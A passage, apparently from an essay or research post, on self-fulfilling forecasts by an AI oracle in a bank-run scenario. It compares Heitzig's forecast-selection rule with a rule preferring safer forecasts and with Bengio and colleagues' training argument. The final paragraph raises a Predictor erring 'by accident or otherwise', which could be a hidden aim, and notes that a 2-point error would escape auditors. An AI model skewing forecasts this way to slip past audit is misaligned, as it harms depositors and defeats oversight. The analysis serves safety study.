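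The oracle's answer also depends on whether it has to be an interval. Suppose depositors react to the most alarming figure they read, and the baseline is 70%. Without that requirement, the answer is a list that starts 70%, 71.8%, 73.8%, 75.9% and continues rising towards 90%, with 90% itself included. With it, the answer is every figure from 70% to 90%. Nobody knows much about how real depositors respond to either kind of answer, and if a wide range alarms them more than any single figure in it would, the interval result no longer applies.

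People can at least make these decisions openly, before they know which bank or company the rule will affect. That is an advantage over an oracle that picks a forecast for reasons nobody can inspect. Bengio and colleagues want audited criteria for the same reason, and Heitzig presents his rule as one such criterion. But a rule that openly prefers the safer forecast is just as easy to audit, and it would have saved the bank. Heitzig's rule is more attractive when people disagree about which outcome is better, as they would about an election.

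No rule of this kind protects against a Predictor that gets the reaction function wrong, by accident or otherwise. If the true baseline is 59% and the Predictor estimates 61%, the report lands on the other side of 60%, and the chance of a run rises from about 29% to about 78%. An auditor could hardly notice a 2-point error in the probability of something that didn't happen. Bengio and colleagues argue that their training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor with dangerous hidden aims, but their argument covers harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and near a threshold like this one, a single small error can ruin a bank.
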